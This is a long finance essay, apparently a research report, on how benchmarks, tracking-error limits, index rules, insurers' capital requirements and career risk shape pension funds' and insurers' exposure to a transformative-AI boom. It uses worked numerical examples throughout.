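### Targets and rebalancing

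A board's strategic asset allocation is its long-term target for each type of asset, such as 60% shares and 40% bonds. Boards usually review it every few years and give each type of asset its own benchmark. Between reviews, when price changes move the portfolio away from its targets, staff rebalance by selling what has risen and buying what has fallen.

In an AI boom, rebalancing would mean selling shares and buying long bonds. Suppose a fund with a 60% target for shares holds $60 million in shares and $40 million in bonds, and news of faster growth raises the shares by 25% and lowers the bonds by 20%. The fund now has $75 million in shares and $32 million in bonds, which puts shares at 70% of the total. To get back to 60%, staff must sell $10.8 million of shares and buy bonds with the money, whatever they think of the yield. These trades limit the rise in yields, much like the purchases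 in the earlier toy market by institutions that leave a scenario out of their forecasts. Boards allow a range around each target, so the trades come late and are often smaller.

Within the share portfolio, nothing returns the weights to their earlier levels after prices move. Most boards use a capitalisation-weighted index, in which a company's weight is its market value divided by the total value of the companies in the index. Index providers usually count only the free float, the shares that the public can trade. If a company with a weight of 7% doubles in price while all the others stand still, its weight rises to 13.1%. An index fund doesn't have to trade, because the shares it already owns have doubled in value, but it now puts about 13 cents of every new dollar it receives into that company's shares.

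### The largest underweight under a 1% limit

A manager who thinks a stock is overpriced can hold less of it than the index does, but a cap on tracking error limits the gap. If the manager cuts the holding by d percentage points and spreads the money over the rest of the index in proportion, then

tracking error = d × s

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the stock's yearly return and the return on the rest of the index. Suppose the stock's volatility is 40% a year, the rest of the index has a volatility of 15%, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Then

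s = √(0.40² + 0.15² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.40 × 0.15) = 0.33

With a limit of 1%, d can be at most 1% ÷ 0.33, or about 3 percentage points. If the stock makes up 7% of the index, a manager who is certain that it will crash must still hold about 4% of the fund in it. Underweighting the stock by that much also uses up the whole limit, so the manager can't act on any other view.

A manager who doubts the whole AI industry has even less room, because AI shares tend to move together. Companies tied to AI investment make up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, according to 金融界. The table uses a weight of 35% for these companies as a group and a standard deviation of 18% for the difference between their return and that of the other companies.

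| Tracking-error limit | Smallest holding of a stock with a 7% weight | Smallest holding of a group with a 35% weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.5% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 29.4% |
| 2% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
| 4% | 0% | 12.8% |

The limit can also force a sceptic to buy after a price rise. Suppose the manager holds 4% in the stock and its price doubles. The index weight rises to 13.1% and the fund's weight to 7.7%. The gap is now 5.4 points and the tracking error is 1.8%. To get back under 1%, the manager has to buy shares worth 2.4% of the fund at twice the old price.

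A manager who expects transformative AI within five years faces the same cap and can hold at most 10% of the fund in that stock. The limit therefore pushes all managers towards the index weight. Whether it adds or removes AI exposure depends on what they would hold without it.

### Ten per cent in AI without a decision

The Equable Institute's estimate of US public plans' AI exposure, 9% to 11% of assets or $578 billion to $707 billion, is close to what index investing alone would produce. About 48% of pension assets in the largest markets are in shares. The United States makes up about 64% of MSCI ACWI, the most widely used global share index, and AI-related companies are about a third of the US market. Multiplying the three gives roughly 10%. The calculation is crude because American public plans own more US shares and more private equity than the average fund, but it suggests that plans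 could reach this exposure without anyone choosing to invest in AI.

Equable's director, Randazzo, likewise writes in *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions* that little of the exposure was an explicit bet on the technology. He gives the example of the $94 billion Los Angeles County employees' fund, whose staff realised this year that it had become concentrated in AI by accident. They put its exposure at between 8% and 19%, depending on which companies count as AI.

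About 85% of the money in Equable's estimate is in 15 companies, all of them in the S&P 500 except SpaceX, according to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*. The seven largest technology companies account for 63%. The estimate relies mostly on the shareholdings that big investors must disclose each quarter, so it misses much of what the funds have in private equity and in loans to AI companies.

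The trade magazine attributes the whole sum to the 25 largest pension systems, while John applies it to all state and local plans. John's reading is probably right. The ten funds with the highest share of assets in AI have about $300 billion in it, and the tenth has 10.4% of its assets there. Randazzo puts the 25 largest systems at about two-thirds of all public plan assets. On that basis, even if each of the other 15 had 10.4% in AI, the 25 together would hold only about $490 billion of it.

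CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees and the country's largest public plan, is tenth on that list, with $65.2 billion in AI companies. It had already sold about two-fifths of its Nvidia shares in six months, going from about 76.4 million at the end of 2025 to 46.1 million on 30 June 2026. The remaining stake would have been worth about $11 billion at the share price's October record and $5.8 billion at the November low. According to 中金在线's *报道称Calpers上半年减码美股七巨头 转进私募股权* (2026), CalPERS cut its direct holdings in all seven big technology companies and spread the money over hundreds of others. A large fund can evidently reduce its AI holdings if it wants to, but after six months of selling CalPERS still held about as much AI stock as index investing would give it.

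Investors who follow index weights buy shares regardless of price, so if their purchases distort the prices of listed AI companies at all, they probably raise them. If share prices lack signs of transformative AI, benchmarks are therefore a poor explanation.

### How a new AI company gets into an index

An index mandate can't make a fund buy a company that isn't in the index. Until 2026 this kept the main AI laboratories out of most pension portfolios, apart from small positions in private equity funds and indirect stakes through shareholders such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

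Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering raised about $93.5 billion from 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, and chip and technology companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. FitzGerald (2026) reported in *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion* that the shares opened at $111.50 and traded near $97 late in the first session.

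Funds that track the S&P 500 can't buy the shares directly until late 2027 at the earliest. The index requires a new company to have traded for 12 months, to have at least 10% of its shares available to the public, and to have made a profit both in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. The index provider considered exempting very large companies but decided in June that size alone should not earn an exception (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026). It did relax the minimum public float for its total-market indices.

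Anthropic doesn't meet any of the three conditions yet. FitzGerald reports that it lost about $81 billion in the first half of 2026, and the shares sold in the offering were worth only about 6% of the company's reported $1.5 trillion valuation. Anthropic will probably meet the waiting-period and float conditions as time passes and early shareholders become free to sell. The profit test could take much longer to pass. S&P 500 funds already own a little of Anthropic through Amazon and Google, which each hold more than 5% of it.

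Other index providers have instead sped up entry for large new companies. Under Nasdaq's *Index Methodology Change Log* (2026), a newly listed company that ranks among the 40 largest members of the Nasdaq-100 after seven trading days will typically join the index after 15. FTSE Russell (2026) introduced a rule that adds large new companies to its US indices after their fifth trading day. SpaceX, which owns the AI laboratory xAI, listed in June and was in the Russell 1000 about a week later. Anthropic's listing fell close to both providers' December reviews, so it could join the Russell 1000 on 11 December and the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). The article cites an estimate by the bank Berenberg that index funds may buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month. Another firm,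 Intropic, put such purchases at 29% of the shares sold, which would be roughly $25 billion.

The float rule makes the forced purchases much smaller than Anthropic's size would imply. An index that counts only tradable shares will at first weight a company valued at $1.5 trillion as if it were worth about $100 billion. As the restrictions on early shareholders end, the float grows and the funds have to buy more. S&P Dow Jones Indices said most of those it consulted wanted it to phase in such increases, and that it may do so in some cases.

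OpenAI is still private, so a fund that tracks a share index can't own it directly, even if the fund's trustees are sure that the company will build transformative AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had both confidentially filed draft prospectuses by August, according to Kanchwala (2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*). That month, OpenAI's finance chief told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November, its president said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

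Benchmarks keep an AI laboratory out of portfolios while it is private and force it in once it has listed, at a price that earlier investors have already pushed up. If most of the gains from transformative AI go to companies that don't yet exist, index funds are likely to buy in late. This delay affects who gets the profits more than prices, because other investors, including some pension funds with private equity programmes, have been free to set the value of the laboratories all along.

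### Why a bond manager can't bet much on higher yields

For a bond fund, tracking error depends mainly on duration. If long-term yields have a standard deviation of about one percentage point a year, a fund whose duration is one year shorter than its benchmark's has a tracking error of about 1%. A manager with a 1% limit and a long-bond benchmark with a duration of 15 years can therefore shorten the fund's duration only to 14 years.

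That is a tiny bet. If real yields jumped from 2% to 6%, the benchmark would lose about 45% of its value and the manager's fund about 43%, assuming constant durations. A manager certain that transformative AI would raise yields could do almost nothing about it within such a mandate.

The board chooses the benchmark, so it could avoid most of the loss by telling the manager to track short-term bonds instead, which would also return the tracking error to zero. A defined-benefit board would then have a mismatch with its liabilities, with the unequal rewards described in the previous section. A defined-contribution plan has no such mismatch, and its default funds mostly hold broad bond indices because that is the usual choice. Its board could switch with little downside, though it would have to explain to members, and perhaps a court, why its bonds differ from everyone else's.

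Bond indices also weight each borrower by the value of its debt, so funds that track corporate bond indices have to lend more to AI companies as those companies borrow more. Corporate pension plans that match the AA discount rate have to do the same.

### Funds that went below the index

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that three large pension funds gave US shares a smaller weight than the global index does. According to 金融界, they were Australian Retirement Trust (about $260 billion), Canada's La Caisse ($388 billion) and Britain's People's Pension (about £45 billion).

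Australian Retirement Trust has gone below its strategic target for US shares. Jimmy Louca, a portfolio manager there, said he didn't expect a dotcom-style collapse but thought prices had run ahead of fundamentals in some areas. Vincent Delisle of La Caisse called AI risk the most important factor in allocating its share portfolio. La Caisse still has more in the US than in any other market, and has been adding companies outside big technology. The People's Pension's main fund had 49% of its global share portfolio in the US, down from 53% at the end of 2025. The index had 64% in the US.

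By the formula above, a manager with a 1% tracking error limit could not have copied the cut the People's Pension made in US shares, from 64% to 49% of the portfolio. If the gap between annual returns on US shares and the rest of the world has a standard deviation of 9%, a 15-point underweight gives a tracking error of about 1.4%. The fund could make the cut because it decides its own allocation. If a third of the US market is AI, the cut lowered the AI share of the portfolio only from about 21% to about 16%.

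Other institutions have also cut their US holdings or plan to. The consulting firm Marsh surveyed 430 institutions with more than $5 trillion, and about a third planned to reduce US shares over the next year, twice as many as a year earlier. In a separate survey of 167 pension institutions with €4.7 trillion, about three-quarters had moved up to 10% of their assets out of the United States, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球养老金巨头，加速撤离美国资产* (2026). The asset manager Amundi co-published that survey and sells the European and emerging-market funds that would benefit from such a shift. Respondents also cited the US deficit and the Trump administration's policies, so these moves can't all be attributed to views about AI.

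New York State's pension fund also cut technology shares before the autumn slump, according to Chief Investment Officer's *New York State Pension Returns 6.1% in Q1*. Departures from benchmarks towards AI are harder to find. Rest, an Australian fund, bought Nvidia early and committed more than $1 billion to a data-centre developer, according to Garaca Djurdjevic's *Super funds bet big on AI’s productivity potential amid global uncertainty* (2025). Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, which does not answer to pension members, has concentrated its US shareholdings in SpaceX, according to AsianInvestor's *PIF concentrates US equities in SpaceX as AustralianSuper confronts AI shifts* (2026).

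Most of the funds that have recently used their freedom have therefore chosen to own less AI. This is fairly good evidence that share benchmarks add to pension funds' AI exposure in 2026. It is weaker evidence about what funds expect from AI, because Louca and Delisle were talking about valuations and concentration, and a fund can expect AI to transform the economy and still think Nvidia is too expensive.

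### Legal limits on big positions

Fund law in the United States and Europe limits how much a fund can put into one company, which could in principle keep the largest AI companies out. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, a US mutual fund that calls itself diversified can hold positions above 5% of its assets only if they together make up no more than a quarter of the fund, so it could hold three stocks at 7% each but not four. Since 2019, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission have let index funds exceed the limit when matching their index requires it.

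The European rules for retail funds, known as UCITS, are stricter for active funds than for index funds. An active fund can hold at most 10% of its assets in one company, and its positions above 5% can't add up to more than 40%. An index fund can hold 20% in one company, or 35% in exceptional market conditions. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced AI chips, has made up more than a tenth of the main emerging-markets index. At that weight, an index fund can match the index's TSMC holding, but an active UCITS fund measured against the same index has to hold less.

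Laws on what funds can hold keep AI exposure out of active funds when one company dominates an index, but they mostly exempt the index funds that own the most. They matter more for investment in private AI laboratories. US mutual funds can hold at most 15% of their assets in investments they can't sell quickly, and UCITS funds can hold at most 10% in unlisted securities. Defined-benefit plans that invest directly face neither limit, though American corporate plans must still diversify under ERISA.

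### Australia's performance test

In most countries a fund that strays from its benchmark risks only complaints and lost clients. Since 2021 Australian law has also penalized funds that fall too far behind. Each year the pension supervisor, APRA, calculates what a fund's strategic allocation would have earned from index returns in each type of asset, and compares that with what the fund's members actually got. The comparison covered up to eight years at first and has covered up to ten since 2023. A default product that falls short by more than half a percentage point a year fails. Its trustees must then notify members in writing, and after two failures in a row the product can't accept new members.

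The test takes a fund's strategic allocation as given. In an AI scenario, a fund that halves its target for bonds also halves the bonds in its benchmark, so it can't fail for that reason. If it keeps its target but buys shorter bonds, any difference in return from the benchmark counts. The test compares private equity with listed shares, so any difference between their returns counts too.

A short-lived bet costs little. If a fund holds 5% less of its assets in US shares than its target, and US shares beat the alternatives by 10 points in a year, the fund loses half a point that year but only 0.05 points when averaged over ten years. It would have to lose half a point every year to fail. An investor who positions for transformative AI and expects to wait a decade is making that kind of persistent bet.

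In the test's first year, 13 of 76 default products failed, and in 2024 none of 57 did. Funds staying closer to their indices could explain part of that improvement, but many of the weak funds merged with stronger ones, which would have raised the pass rate anyway. When the Treasury reviewed the test in 2022, funds and their advisers told it that they had cut active positions and avoided assets that the indices represent poorly. They are well placed to know, though they also wanted an easier test. However, while the test was in force, Australian Retirement Trust went below its US target and Rest committed money to data centres. I think the test discourages small departures from the indices in funds with little margin, but has not stopped large, successful funds from acting on a view.

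### Changing the benchmark itself

Norway's sovereign fund shows how little even a very large investor can do without a new benchmark. The finance ministry sets the fund's benchmark, roughly 70% shares and 30% bonds, and limits its expected tracking error to 1.25%. A division of the central bank, Norges Bank, manages the fund. When the bank wanted to hold far fewer government bonds, it had to ask the ministry to change the benchmark. In September it proposed cutting them from 70% to 50% of the bond benchmark, a shift equal to about 6% of the whole fund, or something like $120 billion.

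The change would do little to prepare the fund for an AI boom, because the money would go into other bonds, and corporate bonds lose about as much as government bonds of the same maturity when real yields rise. The fund would avoid some of the risk of government deficits and would probably lend more to AI companies, because they borrow so much.

CalPERS went further in November 2025, when its board voted to replace separate targets for each type of asset with a total portfolio approach, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The board now sets a reference portfolio of 75% shares and 25% bonds and lets staff depart from it up to a tracking error of 4%. Staff can compare a stake in a private AI laboratory directly with listed shares or bonds, without first finding room in the private equity target.

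A 4% limit would leave staff room to bet substantially for or against AI. If the reference portfolio's shares follow the global index, about 16% of the total portfolio is in AI companies. Moving all of that into other shares would give a tracking error of about 2.9%, using the 18% figure from the table. Removing all interest-rate risk from the bonds would by itself give about 1.5%, assuming a duration of 6. The two risks don't simply add up, so staff could do both and stay under 4% if they took no other active risk. In practice, CalPERS's large private holdings already use up part of the limit, and it is considering a return to hedge funds, according to Hedgeweek's *CalPERS considers hedge fund return 12 years after high-profile exit*.

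CalPERS could already own less AI without the extra freedom of the new approach, since it sold its Nvidia shares before the approach began. It would need that freedom to bet heavily on an AI boom or against long bonds. Staff with no view on AI will still start from a reference portfolio that holds AI companies in proportion to their market value.

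## Do insurers' capital rules leave room for extreme scenarios?

An insurer may buy AI shares or bet against long bonds, but capital rules determine how much of its shareholders' money it must hold against the possible loss. Supervisors base that loss on the kind of bad year that markets have already had. A boom that might begin in ten years therefore hardly affects the requirement, and the chance that an asset will rise eightfold does not affect it at all.

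### What an insurer must be able to survive

Since 2016, the EU's insurance law, Solvency II, has required each insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Some large insurers calculate this capital requirement with their own models, which supervisors must approve. Most use a standard formula, which prescribes a fall in value for each type of asset, such as 39% for shares listed in developed countries and 49% for unlisted shares.

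Both figures rise and fall with the stock market. The formula takes the percentage by which a share index stands above its three-year average, subtracts 8, and adds half the result to the charge, with a limit of 10 percentage points either way (13 from January 2027). If shares are 28% above their average, the charge for listed shares rises from 39% to 49%. In an AI boom, insurers would have to hold more capital against shares as prices rose.

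Bonds that EU governments issue in their own currency carry no capital charge for default risk. They still lose value when yields rise, but the formula applies the same rise to the insurer's liabilities and counts only the net loss. An insurer whose bonds match its liabilities therefore needs no capital for them.

In the United States, state regulators use a formula called risk-based capital, which their national association maintains. For life insurers, the capital charge is 30% for unlisted shares and between 22.5% and 45% for listed ones, depending on how volatile they are. The association chose 30% because it would have covered about 95% of the worst two-year falls in share prices. Charges for bonds reflect defaults over ten years, and US government bonds have no charge.

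### The price of holding 100 of each

Capital is expensive because shareholders expect to earn more on it than the safe rate. The EU rules for valuing insurance liabilities put that extra cost at 6% a year, falling to 4.75% in 2027. Multiplying an asset's capital charge by 6% gives the extra yearly return the asset must earn to cover the cost of that capital.

| Holding of 100 | EU capital | Extra return needed | US life insurer's capital | Extra return needed |
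|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds that match liabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corporate bond rated BBB, duration 10 | 20 | 1.2 points | 1.5 | 0.1 points |
| Listed shares | 39 | 2.3 points | 30 | 1.8 points |
| Unlisted shares in an AI company | 49 | 2.9 points | 30 | 1.8 points |

These figures are for each holding separately. An EU insurer with both blocks of shares would need about 82 of capital instead of 88, because the formula assumes that their losses are not perfectly correlated.

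Suppose an insurer sees a 20% chance that a stake in an AI laboratory will be worth eight times as much in ten years, and an 80% chance that it will be worth half as much. On average the stake doubles, which is a return of 7.2% a year, or 4.2 points more than a bond yielding 3%. That covers the 2.9 extra points in the table. But many insurers hold about twice the minimum capital to protect their credit ratings and dividends, and at that level the stake must earn 5.9 extra points, so the insurer would turn it down. A pension fund with the same forecast would not face this capital charge.

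A bet on higher yields also uses up capital. Suppose an insurer owes a payment in 20 years, the 20-year rate is 3%, and it moves the matching bonds into cash. The formula requires enough capital to cover a 0.87-point fall in the rate, which would make the liability 18.5% larger. Holding that capital costs 1.1% of the liability each year, or about 11% over ten years. If an AI boom lifted the rate to 6%, the liability would shrink by 44%, so a 20% chance of the boom is worth about 9% of the liability, less than the capital costs. On these numbers, the insurer should keep its bonds even if it believes in the boom and thinks the market has ignored it.

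### A ten-year scenario in a one-year test

A 20% chance of a boom within ten years, spread evenly, is about 2.2% a year. That is more than four times the 0.5% annual chance of the one-in-200 loss that Solvency II requires insurers to survive. If supervisors shared this forecast and took the legal standard literally, they would have to include the boom when setting capital requirements.

The standard formula for insurers' capital leaves out extreme AI scenarios because its shocks come from past prices. Supervisors based the charge for listed shares on world share prices since the 1970s. The formula raises a 20-year rate of 3% by one percentage point, while the AI boom scenario used earlier for bond prices raises real yields by four. The nominal 30-year US yield rose by about one point within 2026, so the prescribed shock may be too mild even without a boom.

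An insurer with its own model could add the boom, but it would have to justify the probability to its supervisor without historical data, and adding the boom would probably raise its capital requirement. Solvency II also requires every insurer to assess its own risks over more than one year. An AI scenario would fit naturally in that assessment, and the law doesn't exclude one. From 2027, insurers with material exposure to climate change must include at least two long-term climate scenarios in the assessment, but the law has no equivalent requirement for AI.

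The omission matters most for insurers that sell savings policies. If new investments suddenly paid 6%, many customers would cash in old policies that paid 2%. If an insurer owed them 100 and held 100 in bonds with a duration of eight, it would get only about 73 for the bonds after a four-point rise in yields. The formula includes a scenario in which customers surrender 40% of policies, but it treats market losses and insurance losses as only weakly related, when in a boom the market losses would cause the insurance losses. The Italian insurer Eurovita ran short of capital after interest rates rose in 2022, and the supervisor froze surrenders in early 2023.

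### The ultimate forward rate

A forward rate is the interest rate that today's prices imply for a later period, such as years 20 to 40. Few euro bonds with maturities over 20 years trade often enough to give reliable prices. The EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, EIOPA, therefore uses market rates up to 20 years and then moves the curve towards a fixed ultimate forward rate. EIOPA (2026) kept the euro's ultimate forward rate at 3.30% for 2027.

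The rules require the ultimate forward rate (UFR) to be stable and to change only when long-term expectations do, according to Actuarial Post's *EIOPA consults on methodology to derive UFR under SolvencyII*. In practice, EIOPA calculates it by adding the inflation target, 2% for the euro, to an average of past real interest rates, as the actuarial software company Addactis explains. The rate changes by 0.15 percentage points if the result differs from the current rate by at least that much, and otherwise stays the same.

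The average goes back to 1961, so one year of real rates at 6% would raise it by only about 0.07 percentage points. Even ten such years would lift the ultimate rate only to about 3.9%. The ultimate rate can also fall after market yields rise. Long-term real yields rose sharply in 2022, but the euro ultimate rate fell from 3.45% to 3.30% in 2024, largely because high inflation in 2022 had made that year's real rate very low, according to EIOPA's *Report on the calculation of the UFR for 2024* (2023).

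Suppose an insurer owes €100 in 40 years. The rate is 3% for the first 20 years and 3.3% for the next 20, so the liability is worth €28.92. Investors then come to expect an AI boom that starts in year 20, and the market rate for years 20 to 40 rises to 6%. At market prices the liability is now worth €17.26. If the accounts kept 3.3% for those years, they would still show €28.92. (The current method moves towards the fixed rate gradually over 40 years, so the true effect is smaller.)

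A new method, which applies from 30 January 2027, uses some market prices beyond 20 years and makes the curve converge at 11% a year. In the example, up to 40% of the change in the market rate would enter the accounts, and the liability would fall to about €23.50. The European actuaries' association, AAE (2025), warned that this speed might still make valuations too volatile in some conditions. That volatility would be a problem for insurers with long guarantees, but some of it would reflect news about long-run growth.

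US accounts can respond even more slowly. For many older policies, regulators fix the discount rate in the year of sale, so later changes in expected growth don't affect the reported liability.

The ultimate forward rate keeps a boom out of insurers' accounts, but it probably makes long bond yields higher than they would be if insurers valued everything at market rates. Insurers hedge the value they report, so if a fixed rate makes that value less sensitive to the market, they need fewer very long bonds. Long yields rose when Denmark switched to a formula of this kind in 2012. The ultimate forward rate therefore can't explain why yields are too low.

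### Do the charges move holdings and prices?

The median EU insurer had 50.7% of its assets in bonds and 6% in shares at the end of 2025, according to EIOPA's *Insurance risk dashboard* (2026). The percentage in shares is several times higher at pension funds. Capital charges don't explain all of that gap, because an insurer that has guaranteed fixed payments has good reasons to own bonds even without them.

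Studies of bond downgrades isolate the rule's effect better. When a rating agency cuts a corporate bond from investment grade to junk, an insurer's capital charge rises, from 1.3% to 4.6% for US life insurers in the early 2000s. Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2011) compared insurers with plenty of spare capital to insurers with little, since both had the same news about the company. Insurers with little spare capital were more likely to sell. The bonds they were likely to sell fell in price and later recovered, as one would expect if the rule had caused part of the fall. But Ambrose, Cai and Helwege found little sign of price pressure in downgrades that brought little new information about the company.

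Koijen and Yogo estimated that the average insurer was giving up 96 cents for each extra dollar of capital in November 2008. US regulators let insurers value some policies at less than their true cost in late 2008, so selling such a policy improved an insurer's reported capital even if the sale lost money. Insurers sold annuities at up to 19% below their actuarial value and life insurance at up to 57% below. Koijen and Yogo based their estimate on a comparison of policies with different accounting treatment. The 6% cost in the table therefore applies to calm years. After a crash in AI shares, an insurer short of capital might accept a very low price for them.

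Domanski, Shin and Sushko studied German insurers, whose liabilities had a duration roughly ten years longer than their assets. As yields fell up to 2014, the gap widened and the insurers bought more long bonds, even though the bonds had become more expensive. Other types of investor didn't behave this way. This fits the preferred-habitat model, in which such purchases lower long yields. But falling yields and insurers' purchases reinforce each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

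These effects don't come on top of the estimate from the comparison of 26 countries, which already counted insurers' assets.

### Easier terms for long-term shares

The Solvency II revision also applies from 30 January 2027. The Commission published the detailed rules in February 2026, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026). The rules free up capital, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) urges insurers to use it for productive investment, including venture capital. Supervisors are to monitor how insurers use it.

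The most relevant change concerns shares that insurers commit to hold for more than five years on average. These carry a capital charge of only 22%, but the conditions used to be hard to meet. Under the revision, an insurer can qualify by showing in one of two standard ways that it could avoid a forced sale. According to the asset manager Neuberger Berman, a life insurer can do this by showing that the liabilities behind the shares have a duration of more than ten years. The charge drops to 17.6% if a public programme takes on a fifth of the risk.

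At a 22% charge, the stake in the AI laboratory would need to earn 2.6 extra points a year even at an insurer that holds twice the minimum capital, which is less than the 4.2 points expected. An insurer that had turned the stake down because of the charge could now buy it, provided it was part of a qualifying portfolio. The revision therefore weakens one of the clearer regulatory barriers to AI exposure, though it will take a few years of holdings data to see whether insurers respond.

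### When an insurer takes over a pension plan

British annuity providers work under an exception that suits long-term lending. An insurer may discount its pension payments at a rate above the risk-free rate if the payments from its assets closely match them. The difference, called the matching adjustment, is the extra yield on the assets minus an allowance for defaults and downgrades.

Suppose an insurer owes £100 in 20 years, the safe rate is 4%, and it backs the promise with loans that yield 5.5%. After subtracting an allowance of 0.5 points for credit risk, it can discount at 5%, which values the liability at £37.69 instead of £45.64. The insurer gains about £8 of capital on the first day, long before it knows whether the borrowers will repay. The allowance is based on historical defaults and credit spreads, so it is a weak guide to the risk of borrowers as new as AI data-centre developers.

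Shares don't qualify for the matching adjustment because their payments aren't predictable, but debt from a data centre with a long lease may. The adjustment therefore keeps AI shares out of annuity portfolios and makes AI debt attractive, much as the AA discount rate does for American corporate plans.

When pension schemes transfer their pensions to insurers, these incentives begin to apply to money they didn't affect before. British schemes transferred roughly £50 billion of pensions to insurers in each of 2023 and 2024. For example, a scheme with £300 million in a global share index fund has about £60 million of it in AI companies. Before a transfer, the scheme sells most of its shares, including those in AI companies, because the insurer wants bonds and cash. Some AI lending may replace the AI shares.

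If an AI boom pushed yields up, plans that aren't fully hedged would be better funded, and more employers could afford to transfer their pensions to insurers. Some plans would then sell AI shares sooner than they otherwise would.

In the United States, insurers must hold less than a tenth of the capital against a BBB bond that the EU formula requires, so those that take over American pensions can hold far more corporate and private debt. This leaves them more exposed if AI borrowers fail, while they earn only the agreed interest if AI succeeds.

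### Have supervisors tested an AI scenario?

A British parliamentary committee called for AI-specific stress tests in January 2026 (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability replied in April that staff were analysing a range of economic outcomes from AI investment and adoption to inform later stress tests (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

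The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), mentioned earlier, is the closest thing so far to an AI stress test. The scenario, published in June, begins with a geopolitical shock that disrupts supply chains. Fear of competition from AI lowers the value of software companies, while costly energy and a shortage of hardware slow the development of new models, so the productivity gains are small. British technology shares fall by 50% and the whole market by 35%. British output shrinks by 4%, and a large foreign life insurer with heavy private investments suffers losses that make people doubt its survival.

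The Bank's policy rate rises to 7% in this scenario, which would test some of the same positions as an AI boom. But inflation, which also peaks at 7%, causes the rise, and growth is weak for years. An insurer could pass the test with a portfolio that would do badly if AI raised both growth and real yields.

The European Central Bank simulated a severe shock to private credit, a growing source of money for AI companies. Here too, the danger is that hopes for AI fade. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that pension funds lost the most relative to their assets, and The Asia Business Daily put their simulated losses at 5–6% of total assets.

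The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the BIS, an international bank owned by central banks, includes a simulation with a path named "transformative AI". The report's charts show yearly growth of no more than 5% and a natural real interest rate (the rate that keeps the economy in balance) of no more than about 2% in 2040. That growth is far below the 30% in the asset-pricing papers, and the simulation doesn't test any institution.

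According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank thought by November that AI investment might be pushing up real interest rates worldwide. Its next planned stress test with an AI element covers cyberattacks (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). No supervisor appears to have published a test in which AI succeeds and real yields jump.

Even if a stress test included an extreme scenario, insurers might not need more capital. The Bank of England's *Life Insurance Stress Test* does not feed into British insurers' capital requirements, unlike the test for banks, which feeds into theirs. The next life insurance test is due in January 2028, according to the Bank of England (2026).

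## Does career risk keep managers from betting early?

Career risk is the chance that clients or an employer will drop a manager over a position that is unusual and, for a time, wrong. It may lead a manager with spare capital and room under the tracking-error limit to leave a portfolio unprepared for transformative AI. Clients judge managers over a few years, but the AI boom may take ten to arrive, so an early bet can end a career.

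### Why it is safer to be wrong in company

John Maynard Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that most professional investors try to guess what the market will pay for an asset in a few months. An investor who believes an asset is worth 30 has little reason to buy it at 25 if they expect the market to value it at 20 three months later. Keynes thought boards and committees would see an investor who looks further ahead as rash. A successful bet would strengthen that view, and the board would show little mercy if the bet lost money for a while, which was likely. He concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

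Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy each other even if clients don't mind unusual bets and only want to know which managers are skilled. Suppose a client employs two managers, Anna and Ben. Each is equally likely to be able or to be guessing, and neither knows which. There is a 50% chance of an AI boom. Able managers correctly predict whether it will happen 80% of the time, and guessers 50%. Two able managers study the same evidence, so they always agree, even when they are wrong.

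Anna decides first and buys AI shares. Ben's own research suggests staying out. If the client assumes that both act on their own research, this is the chance the client will later give to Ben being able:

| Ben's decision | A boom comes | No boom comes |
|---|---|---|
| Buys, like Anna | 65% | 46% |
| Stays out | 13% | 53% |

Ben's reputation suffers badly if he is wrong alone, but only a little if he is wrong along with Anna, because the same evidence could have misled two able managers. His research and Anna's cancel out, so he puts the chance of a boom at 50%. His expected rating is 56% if he buys and 33% if he stays out. Staying out would be the better choice for him only if he were at least about 88% sure that no boom was coming.

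A client who works this out will learn nothing from Ben's purchase and will leave his rating at 50%, which is still better than 33%. If a hundred more managers reason as Ben does, they will all copy Anna, whether she buys or stays out, and the price will reflect only her research.

Scharfstein and Stein thought the result depended on able managers making the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in a published comment that herding in the model doesn't need this, except in special cases. A manager who only wants to be right will also copy Anna if her decision and common opinion together outweigh his own research.

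### Three poor years

Suppose a position costs 1.5% a year until some event happens, the event has a 10% chance each year, and clients leave after three poor years. The chance that three years pass without the event is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and in that case the clients leave with a loss of about 4.5%.

The position may still be a good one. An owner who never gives up pays the cost of holding it for nine years on average, or 13.5% in total. If the event brings a gain of 40%, the average profit is 26.5%. Clients who give up after three years still earn about 7% on average, but all of that profit comes from the 27% of cases in which the event arrives in time. The manager's career depends much more on how often the bet works than on its average profit.

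For an AI boom the odds are usually worse. The table gives the chance that clients leave before the boom comes.

| Chance of a boom within ten years | Clients wait 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| 50% | 81% | 71% | 50% |
| 65% (10% a year) | 73% | 59% | 35% |

### Whom employers and pension plans dismiss

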